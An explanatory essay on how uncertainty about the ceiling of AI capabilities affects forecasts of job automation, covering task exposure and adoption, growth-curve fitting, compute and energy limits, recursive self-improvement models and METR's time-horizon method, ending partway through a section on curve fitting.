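# Uncertainty about the ceiling of AI capabilities and forecasts of how much work will be automated

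## What is a capability ceiling, and how does it bear on jobs?

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that they used to pay people to do, and forecasters disagree widely about how far this will go. Some expect AI to change office work slowly over several decades, while others expect it to do most of that work within one decade. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how capable AI will eventually become, which nobody yet knows. Every such forecast depends on an assumption about this, but many leave it unstated.

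The *capability ceiling* is the most that AI systems could eventually do. The limit might be one of principle, since some problems are beyond any machine that obeys the laws of physics. It might also come from a lasting shortage of something AI needs, such as computing power or electricity. The difference matters little for job forecasts, because people would keep the tasks that AI can never do in either case.

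The *capability frontier* is what the best existing systems can do at a given date. It has moved a long way recently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that current systems have, among other feats, converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. One common measure of the frontier is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The pace of progress is how fast the frontier moves. It is separate from the ceiling, because a fast-moving frontier may be close to its ceiling or far below it.

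*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI able to perform all the work tasks that humans can, though definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues use the term for AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for systems that could automate most cognitive labour. The ceiling may lie below AGI or above it. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would stall at or near human intelligence, partly because anyone with enough computers can copy a digital system or speed it up, which nobody can do with a brain. They still expect the date and level of any plateau to remain hard to predict.

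### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually ask which of a job's tasks a machine can do, rather than whether it can do the whole job. A *task* is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The standard catalogue is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that links 923 occupations to their tasks in nearly 18,800 occupation-task pairs.

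*What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies this view to nursing. In its example, AI leaves some of a nurse's tasks alone, such as bathing patients, which it cannot do. It *augments* others, helping the nurse do them better or faster, such as drafting discharge instructions, monitoring patients remotely, and planning the care for a shift. It may *automate* a few, such as charting vital signs or ordering supplies, by doing them in the nurse's place. It also creates new tasks, because somebody has to check how well the AI triages patients and review the care plans it proposes. Bundles of tasks changed in this way long before AI. Hardly any nurse writes paper charts by hand now, and thirty years ago nobody monitored patients from a distance.

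The nurse in this example keeps her job and spends more of it talking with patients. A list of tasks is not enough to predict whether the hospital will keep employing as many nurses, because that depends on how much more care people want and who will pay for it.

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that analysts judge AI able to do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Researchers often count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) apply this test in *Who Counts as Exposed?* and stress that exposure is neither displacement nor a forecast of wages. An exposure score reflects someone's judgment, in a particular year, of what the most advanced AI could do, and it gives little information about the ceiling.

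*Adoption* is the share of the tasks AI could do for which people actually use it. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, describe nested layers: what AI can do, what available tools make usable, what workers use, and what they hand over to an AI agent, a program that carries out work in many steps. They studied about 888,000 publicly posted instruction files for such agents. The files matched the work of the best-paid and most highly educated occupations less closely than technical feasibility would suggest. The evidence comes mostly from technically adept early adopters, so it may misrepresent the professions as a whole, but it does show that people don't always hand a task to AI when they could.

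### A worked example with 100 hours

Take 100 hours of paid work, spread across a whole economy. Suppose AI could do 30 of them. Suppose people use it for 40 per cent of those 30, which makes 12 hours, and that half of the 12 need no worker at all. Machines then do 6 hours alone, and workers do another 6 with AI's help:

100 hours × 30% (AI could do) × 40% (people use it) × 50% (no worker) = 6 hours

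The 30 and the 40 come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's guide. The paper assumes them for the start of 2030 in the middle one of its three scenarios, and it weights tasks by wages instead of hours. The final 50 per cent is a round number for illustration. The next example changes only the hours that AI could do.

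| Hours AI could do | Hours people use it for (40%) | Hours machines do alone (half of those) | Most that machines could ever do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| 60 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| 90 | 36 | 18 | 90 |

The last column treats the hours AI could do as a permanent ceiling, and assumes that people use AI wherever they can and that no worker stays involved. It gives the upper bound on the *scope of automation*, the share of today's human work that machines end up performing. If the ceiling is 30 hours, automation cannot go past 30, however cheap AI becomes or however keen managers are to use it. Once AI can do all 100 hours, a higher ceiling cannot increase the scope, although it could affect how cheaply and how well machines do the work.

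When the economy gets near the bound is a different matter, and here pace and adoption decide. Korinek and colleagues let both the share of tasks that AI affects and the share of uses it reaches follow a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. For the hours AI could do in year *t*, the formula is

hours(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

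where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the year in which the curve reaches half of *M*, and *k* sets how steep it is. Put *M* at 60, *t*₀ at 2030 and *k* at 1. AI could then do about 7 of the 100 hours in 2028, 30 in 2030 and 53 in 2032. Move *t*₀ to 2040 and every one of those dates slips by ten years, while the 60 stays where it was.

Slow adoption can delay automation even after AI is capable of it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that systems able to automate most cognitive labour may exist for a considerable time before widespread automation happens. In Anthropic's middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet people still do most knowledge tasks without it.

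This is also why we can learn so little about the ceiling from the amount of automation in the economy today. Six automated hours are equally consistent with a ceiling of 30 and 40 per cent adoption, a ceiling of 60 and 20 per cent adoption, or a ceiling of 90 and about 13 per cent adoption. Korinek and colleagues make a similar point about AI's muted effects on the labour market so far, which could mean that the effects will stay modest or that a far larger change has only just begun.

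Automating six hours of work does not mean losing six hours of employment, either, because some come back as new tasks. If one new hour of human work appeared for every two that machines took over, the net loss would be three hours. Demand may also grow, since people tend to buy more work when it is cheaper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in May, saying that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent would expand to fill people's time and multiply what they produce (Fortune, 2026). But jobs can still be lost. *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Tawil (2026), gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises but employment falls, because shoppers do not buy much more when the tills change.

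Two economic measures recur in these forecasts. The first, *total factor productivity* (TFP), is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the case with 30 per cent of tasks and 40 per cent adoption, Korinek and colleagues calculate that AI raises TFP by about 3 per cent whether it automates or augments tasks, to a first approximation. The second, the *labour share*, is the part of national income that workers receive, about 60 per cent in the United States today. Automation tends to lower it because when a machine takes over a task, the whole wage for that task passes to the machine's owner, however small the saving.

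### Risk and deep uncertainty

A life insurer does not know which of its customers will die this year, but it can predict fairly accurately how many will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can calculate them. *Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a fuller definition that covers disagreement over the right model of how the world works, the probabilities to use in it, and how to value the results.

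Uncertainty about the capability ceiling is partly uncertainty about which growth model to use. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, to measurements that others had read as exponential growth, and found that the data supported it about as well. Early data from an S-curve look much like data from an exponential, so people who accept the same measurements can still expect different futures. Genewein and colleagues add a third possibility, in which AI speeds up AI research and growth becomes faster than exponential until some friction stops it at an unknown point.

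There is also little basis for assigning probabilities to how far AI capabilities will advance. Insurers can estimate odds from records of many past lives, but there is no comparable record of AI technologies that have run their course. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, drew up four classes of scenario for 2030 and judged all of them plausible, including one in which capabilities stay largely unchanged. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

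*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected probabilities for AI progress from economists, AI company staff and others. These forecasts are useful, but they concern the level AI will have reached by 2030, which anyone will be able to check in 2030. There is no date by which a forecast of the ceiling can be checked. A person can still hold a private probability for the ceiling, but there is no shared basis for correcting it, and this is the main reason for treating the ceiling as deeply uncertain. People who foresaw exactly the same future, very rich and with little paid work, might still disagree about whether to welcome it because their values differ.

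Analysts who accept this tend to use tools other than a single forecast. A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of a possible future, not a prediction. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five, with separate ratings for capability, adoption and worker displacement. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Karger and colleagues, for example, ask what economic growth would be if AI progress turned out to be rapid. A *signpost* is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that one scenario is becoming more likely or that a plan should change. For instance, a government might decide today to expand income support if unemployment among office workers passes a stated level.

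### Three questions inside one argument

At the low end of current claims, Karger and colleagues cite a projection that AI will add 1.5 per cent to economic output by 2035, and Fortune reports that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory sees no significant impact on the United States so far. At the high end, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. In June 2026 he said lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

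Karger and colleagues observe that debates about AI and jobs often run three questions together: how capable AI will become, what that would do to growth and employment, and what governments should do about it. People who agree on one question can disagree on another. Tawil sorts the prominent voices into the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly a decade, the patient, who expect gradual change over several decades, and the excited, who expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. The alarmed and the patient differ mainly over how quickly AI will improve and how quickly firms will adopt it. The alarmed and the excited may agree on both points and still differ over how many new jobs will appear. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, beliefs about economic effects of this kind explained more of the experts' disagreement than beliefs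 about the pace of AI did.

Policy depends on the answers to both of the other questions. It also affects what happens to jobs. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* lists policy responses among the factors that will determine the outcome, along with adoption and how the workforce adapts. If the effects stay small, retraining and existing benefits may be enough. Korinek and colleagues suggest that if machines come to do most of the work, the way people receive an income may have to change.

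## What could limit what AI is able to do?

The best reason to think machines could match people at mental work is that brains already do it. A brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so at least one physical system can review contracts and prove theorems. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, quantified this argument in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025).

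### The argument from the brain

Erdil was objecting to forecasters who picture future AI as a better version of today's. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and could not do. Programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, the abilities that stood out nine years later, do not appear in it. For a task that AI can barely do yet, Erdil prefers to ask what resources the brain uses to do it. Four conditions should then be enough for a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, to perform any cognitive task that people can:

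- It runs at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the brain's estimated speed.
- Its training uses 10²⁴ operations. A person lives for about a billion seconds before turning 30, and a billion seconds at that speed comes to 10²⁴.
- Its developers have a good enough learning algorithm, which should take up much less than 100 megabytes and need much less than 10⁴⁵ operations to find.
- It learns from as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

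The two bounds on the algorithm come from biology. Children inherit instructions for growing a brain that can learn, not the knowledge they later acquire. Those instructions are in DNA, so they cannot be longer than the genome. Evolution produced them, and thermodynamics limits how much useful computation could have happened in the process, which gives the figure of 10⁴⁵.

Erdil judged in March 2025 that developers already had enough computing speed, training computation and, for most tasks, data. Leading systems had passed 10²⁴ training operations about two years earlier. Because AI still did not outperform people at every task, Erdil concluded that its learning algorithms must be worse than the brain's in many domains.

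The speculative part is how long the search for a better algorithm might take. Erdil assumes that the total computing needed lies somewhere between what developers have used so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. With no reason to favour any point in that range, Erdil gives every tenfold increase in the total the same chance of success (a log-uniform distribution). Erdil expects the total to grow about 1,000-fold, or three tenfold steps, by the end of the decade. If developers have already used 10³⁰ operations, 15 steps remain and the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20 per cent. If they have used 10²⁶, 19 steps remain and the chance is 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

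Erdil starts from the 20 per cent and halves it, in case the model is wrong, to get a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil argues that the true chance should be well above that, because developers can make up for a poor algorithm by spending more on training and running it. They can also train a model once and copy it, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

### How firm the premises are

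Nobody has measured the brain's computing speed directly. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated it at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times Erdil's figure, which would raise the training total to 10²⁵. An error of that size changes little, because a single data-centre chip from 2022, Nvidia's H100, already does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and developers use many thousands of them at once. The error could be larger if much of the brain's work happens in the chemistry inside its cells, which a count of signals between cells leaves out.

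The human genome has about three billion letters, which come to roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. The figure of 100 megabytes makes sense if most of that DNA is repetitive or does nothing, as many geneticists believe. Either number is tiny beside a large AI model, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The genome does not hold everything needed to produce human intelligence, since DNA only works inside a living cell and a child also learns from other people. But a cell's machinery is unlikely to hold much information about how to reason, and what a child learns from other people counts as data.

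Data is more likely to limit AI than it seems, even though developers have far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children learn largely by acting and seeing what happens, and no archive of text records that experience. Where a job depends on experience that nobody writes down, AI may lack the data a trainee gets by doing the work. Erdil claims only that the data condition holds for most tasks.

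The even spread is the weakest premise because it reflects ignorance about where the right algorithm lies. The table shows how the sum changes if the upper end of the range drops from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰.

| Search so far (operations) | Upper end of the range | Tenfold steps left | Chance of success within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 19 | 16% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 15 | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | 14 | 21% |
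| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10 | 30% |

All four rows are based on the assumption that the algorithm will be found before the search reaches the upper end. The calculation therefore treats the ceiling for mental work as at least as high as human ability, and the 10 per cent is an estimate of pace. Anyone who thinks the ceiling is lower in principle has to argue that brains do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued this, but few computer scientists or neuroscientists accept his case. The argument from the brain also does not show how far AI could exceed human ability.

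### Tasks that people may already do nearly as well as possible

Some tasks may leave little room to do better than a skilled person does now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known advocates of this idea, which they put forward in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In chess, by contrast, calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They defend their prediction in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and do not claim that AI progress will stop.

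Forecasting may be a task where greater intelligence soon stops helping much. Forecasts are often judged by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, given all the information anyone has. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A good forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, which is already close to the best possible. No amount of intelligence can bring the expected score below 0.21 without more information. Narayanan and Kapoor call this remaining error the irreducible error, and they think that trained teams are close to it.

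The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never assumed that biology sets the limit. They argue that people forecast well because of their training and tools, which include AI, so better AI raises human performance too. They also accept that the irreducible error shrinks as data improves, for example through better polling. In the example above, if further information showed that the candidate's chances were 90 per cent, the best possible expected score would fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

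This answer protects the claim, but it makes the contest between people and machines hard to define once a forecasting team uses AI for most of its reading and reasoning. For jobs, the more useful test is whether the people on the team still improve the result. Chess suggests that they may stop doing so. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, strong players working with a chess program could beat the program alone. The programs then improved until a human partner added almost nothing. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post replying to the essay, uses the history of chess to illustrate how the essay's argument may age, and counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that evidence has overturned or soon will.

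The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments on influence. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for AI to match humans at persuasion. Influencing someone in an experiment is also much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

Even if the prediction is right, it puts hardly any limit on automation. An employer who pays analysts for forecasts could save money with a machine that only matches their accuracy, and the argument about irreducible error does not rule out such a machine. Forecasts might therefore become cheaper but not much better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to be slow because organisations and laws take a long time to adapt, and say that their view does not depend on AI capabilities reaching a limit.

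### Physical work

The brain's example covers thinking, but many jobs also require manual skill. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called *Moravec's paradox*: it is fairly easy to make machines do things that people find hard, such as playing a decent game of draughts, and very hard to make them do what a one-year-old does without effort, such as recognising a cup and picking it up. The usual explanation is that animals have depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make the brain extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with many mistakes, so we notice the effort and think of it as the difficult part.

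The paradox fits the argument from the brain. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first in the tasks where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in its algorithms. Scientific reasoning is a good candidate on both counts, while seeing and moving are poor ones. Results up to early 2026 largely match this pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

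A care worker turning a patient in bed adjusts grip and force by touch from moment to moment, as the patient shifts and the sheets slide. A robot doing this job can't undo dropping a patient the way a program can delete a bad paragraph and try again. Robots also have little data to learn this kind of work from, because the internet holds trillions of words but hardly any recordings of how hard a nurse pulls. Developers can collect such data by having robots practise, but this happens in real time and wears out the robots. Robots can also practise in simulation, but simulations copy soft objects and friction imperfectly.

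In July 2026 Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that interprets video for robots, puts the steps of a task in order, and lets several robots work together. These abilities mostly involve perception and planning. Deciding which cup to pick up first is closer to the reasoning that AI already does well, and better planning may not help much with grip. Nobody has a good measure of how far robots' physical skills lag behind. There is no robot equivalent of the time horizons that researchers use to track progress in software. Erdil pointed out in 2025 that robotics had no high-quality benchmarks, or standard tests, and that existing systems would do badly on them anyway. He also warned that low scores would not necessarily mean slow progress, because scores on AI benchmarks have rarely risen in a straight line.

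Suppose that 40 of the 100 hours of work in the last section's example need hands. While robots remain too clumsy for that work, the ceiling is at most 60 hours, however well AI reasons. If robots reach human dexterity, the ceiling could rise to 100. Actual automation would still lag, because companies can copy software at almost no cost but have to build each robot.

### Computing power, data and electricity

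Even if no principle limits what AI can do, a shortage of money could. Erdil's estimate depends on developers increasing the computing they put into the search 1,000-fold in under six years, more than tripling it every year. If computing tripled each year and a dollar bought 40 per cent more of it each year, spending would still have to more than double annually and would be about 45 times higher after five years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Forty-five times that is over $9 trillion, more than a quarter of what the US economy produces in a year. No company could afford it unless AI had by then become an enormous business. On these assumptions, money would become the limit in the early 2030s, and earlier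 for any developer that could not convince investors that the revenue was coming.

The same calculation shows that the search would slow sharply if yearly computing stopped growing. A running total that has tripled every year is about one and a half times the latest year's amount. If yearly computing then stayed level, the next tenfold increase in the total would take 13 or 14 years, and the one after that about 135 years. If the search starts from 10³⁰ and uses up three tenfold steps by 2030, 12 are left, each with about an 8 per cent chance of success. Under this model, a lasting shortage of computing could keep AI below human level for generations, even though the brain proves that physics does not rule out human-level intelligence.

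The model is probably too pessimistic in assuming that human researchers are no better at searching than evolution, which had no goal. Finding better ideas with the same amount of computing would shorten the search, though nobody knows by how much.

Of these shortages, data looks like the easiest to overcome for written work. A person becomes competent after seeing a small fraction of the text that AI developers use, so if AI runs out of text, the underlying problem is that it learns inefficiently. Developers have also found ways to rely less on new text. Bengio and colleagues describe how recent gains have increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training and from *inference-time scaling*, which means letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The supply of chips and power still limits these methods. A shortage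 of data on physical skills is harder to overcome, because most of that data doesn't exist yet.

Electricity limits how much work AI can do at once more directly than it limits what AI can do. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, or 35 times as much as a brain, for a similar number of operations. As a rough calculation, suppose one chip could do one person's mental work. It could run all 168 hours of the week, as many as about four full-time workers, so some 40 million chips could supply as many hours as the 160 million or so people who work in the United States. They would draw about 27 gigawatts before counting cooling, roughly 5 per cent of average US electricity generation. If each AI worker needed 100 chips, the same hours would take more than five times all the electricity the country generates. Whether power is a minor constraint or an absolute barrier therefore depends on how efficient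 the algorithms turn out to be, which nobody knows.

New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a shortage of chips or power can last a long time without being permanent. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but they still think that bottlenecks in data or energy could slow or halt progress before 2030.

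### Could AI research by AI remove the limits?

AI might loosen these limits by speeding up AI research itself. The most direct evidence on this from inside a leading company is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. Even so, The News International reports that AI writes over 75 per cent of the lab's production code. Code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement rose from nearly 44 per cent of the total in April to 91 per cent in September, but around 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

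Making one task much faster can speed up the whole project by much less. If writing code takes 30 per cent of the time in an AI project and AI makes it ten times faster, a project that took 100 days now takes 73, which is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the project would still take 70 days, because researchers have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. If the lab has meanwhile used up its easy ideas, its overall progress might be no faster than before.

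On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but how often a company releases models need not track how fast capabilities grow. Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with the October report's finding of no acceleration, because AI can contribute a good deal to each new model while the overall pace stays much the same. The pace may also have changed since the report's data were collected, since the share of AI-assisted changes had doubled in five months. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured result.

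*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models what it would take for AI research to speed itself up. It distinguishes *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from *efficiency*, the research output that each unit of computing yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress, as the 70 days do in the example above. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why activities that resist productivity gains take up a growing share of costs. In this model, lasting acceleration therefore requires AI to keep taking over new research tasks.

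*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from the extreme case in which AI does all of the research. Call the quality of AI software *A*. Its growth rate is then

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort adds to progress, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Everything depends on which of the two is larger. If *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.2, software that is ten times better improves about 1.6 times as fast, and the process feeds on itself. If *β* exceeds *λ* by 0.2, the growth rate falls by more than a third with each tenfold improvement, so progress slows down although no person is holding it up. The paper considers a point at which progress runs ten times faster than today and a year's worth takes about five weeks. With a gap of 0.2, software would have to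 become 100,000 times better to get there.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a threshold for today's situation, in which AI does part of the work. Its very rough calibration puts the threshold at an elasticity of 0.15, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in AI capabilities, as measured by an index from Epoch AI, raises effective research effort by 0.15 per cent. At that rate, doubling the capability measure would add about 11 per cent to effective research effort. The paper has almost no evidence on the actual elasticity, because studies of how much AI speeds up researchers do not report their results in a form that yields it, so a company such as Google DeepMind could be on either side of the threshold without knowing.

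If the threshold were passed, better software would ease the shortages of money and electricity, perhaps quickly, by getting more out of existing chips. In the full-automation model, one route is that developers need less computing to train a system of a given ability, so they can train a more capable one on the same chips. But AI systems that do research also use computing, and the chips that run them can't train the next model at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

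Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie partly outside the technology, and a better design does not remove them. This is persuasive when progress depends on power stations that take years to build, or on data about physical skills that someone has to collect. It is less persuasive for purely mental work, where a better algorithm might need neither. If AI could do most mental work but robots remained poor, software could improve until it reached the limits of the existing chips. Progress would then depend on how fast people could build more of them.

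## Why can't the trend so far show where progress will stop?

Forecasters who cannot derive the ceiling from physics or economics often look for signs in measurements that progress is slowing. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth always ends eventually, but forecasters can learn little about where it will level off by fitting an S-curve to these measurements, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its top.

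### Different ceilings, same early path

The logistic curve from the example of 100 hours of work can also describe a time horizon:

*h* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *h* is the horizon in hours, *K* the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the date of the inflection point. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it makes no difference. The curve is then almost exactly *x* = *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), the path that the horizon would follow if there were no ceiling. Written in terms of *x*, the formula becomes

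*h* = *x* / (1 + *x*/*K*)

The ceiling now appears only in the fraction *x*/*K*, which is tiny while the horizon is short. The table compares two curves that share an exponential path but have ceilings of 100 and 10,000 hours.

| Exponential path *x* (hours) | Horizon if the ceiling is 100 hours | Horizon if the ceiling is 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 33 | 50 |
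| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

Early data determine the growth rate and early path of the time horizon but not its ceiling, because a curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point passes through almost the same points. When the horizon is about one hour, two such curves are 35 seconds apart, even though one ceiling is 100 times the other. For curves on the same early path, a ceiling 100 times higher delays the inflection point by 6.6 doublings, or about two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently.

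Slower growth is a useful sign of a ceiling only late in the curve. The growth rate on a logistic curve is *r*(1 − *h*/*K*), where *r* is the early growth rate, *h* the current level and *K* the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by a tenth, so a doubling that used to take 3.6 months takes 4. At half the ceiling, it takes 7.2 months. The early growth rate also roughly doubled between METR's first estimate and its latest one, and a change that large easily hides a slowdown of a tenth.

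### How METR estimates a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's method and reanalyse its data. Both are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. The method has four steps:

1. METR writes a set of tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The set they studied has 228.
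2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.
3. Each AI attempts the tasks without help, usually several times each.
4. METR fits a curve to the AI's chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

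If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *α* reflects the AI's ability and *β* is how fast its chances fall with each doubling of the task's length. Suppose an AI succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1, and each doubling halves the odds. They are 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and even on four-hour tasks, so its time horizon is four hours. On 16-hour tasks it still succeeds a fifth of the time.

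METR then plots each AI's horizon against its release date. It doesn't use the dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth.

The time horizon does not measure how much of a job an AI can do. Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a two-hour task is one that a new hire with little context could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

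### The error bars are wider than the gap

Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 12 hours on the exponential path, a ceiling of 100 hours gives a horizon of 10.7 hours and a ceiling of 10,000 hours gives 12.0. The difference is a little over an hour, while the confidence interval is about 60 hours wide. Even at *x* = 50, where the two ceilings give horizons of 33 and 50 hours, both values fall inside the interval.

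Errors in the estimated task lengths don't cancel over many models, as random errors partly would, because every model faces the same tasks. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final estimates. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were off by as much as individual people's times differ. A ceiling fitted at 100 hours could then be anywhere from 43 to 230 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

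### A plateau that did not arrive

METR tried a logistic curve in its original study, found an inflection point far in the future and ruled out a plateau any time soon. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, challenged this in February 2026 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, by minimising squared error. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

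The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The unit is probably square minutes, given the length of the horizons, which would make the typical miss about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 for the exponential. But METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same at two minutes as at two hours. Squared error in minutes gives the older models almost no weight and favours whichever curve passes closest to the newest few. The logistic curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and it becomes an exponential when its ceiling is very high, so it can hardly fit worse on the same objective. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves were fitted to different objectives and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it.

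Their second model tries to explain the shape. It splits a model's horizon into two parts and multiplies them:

*h* = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

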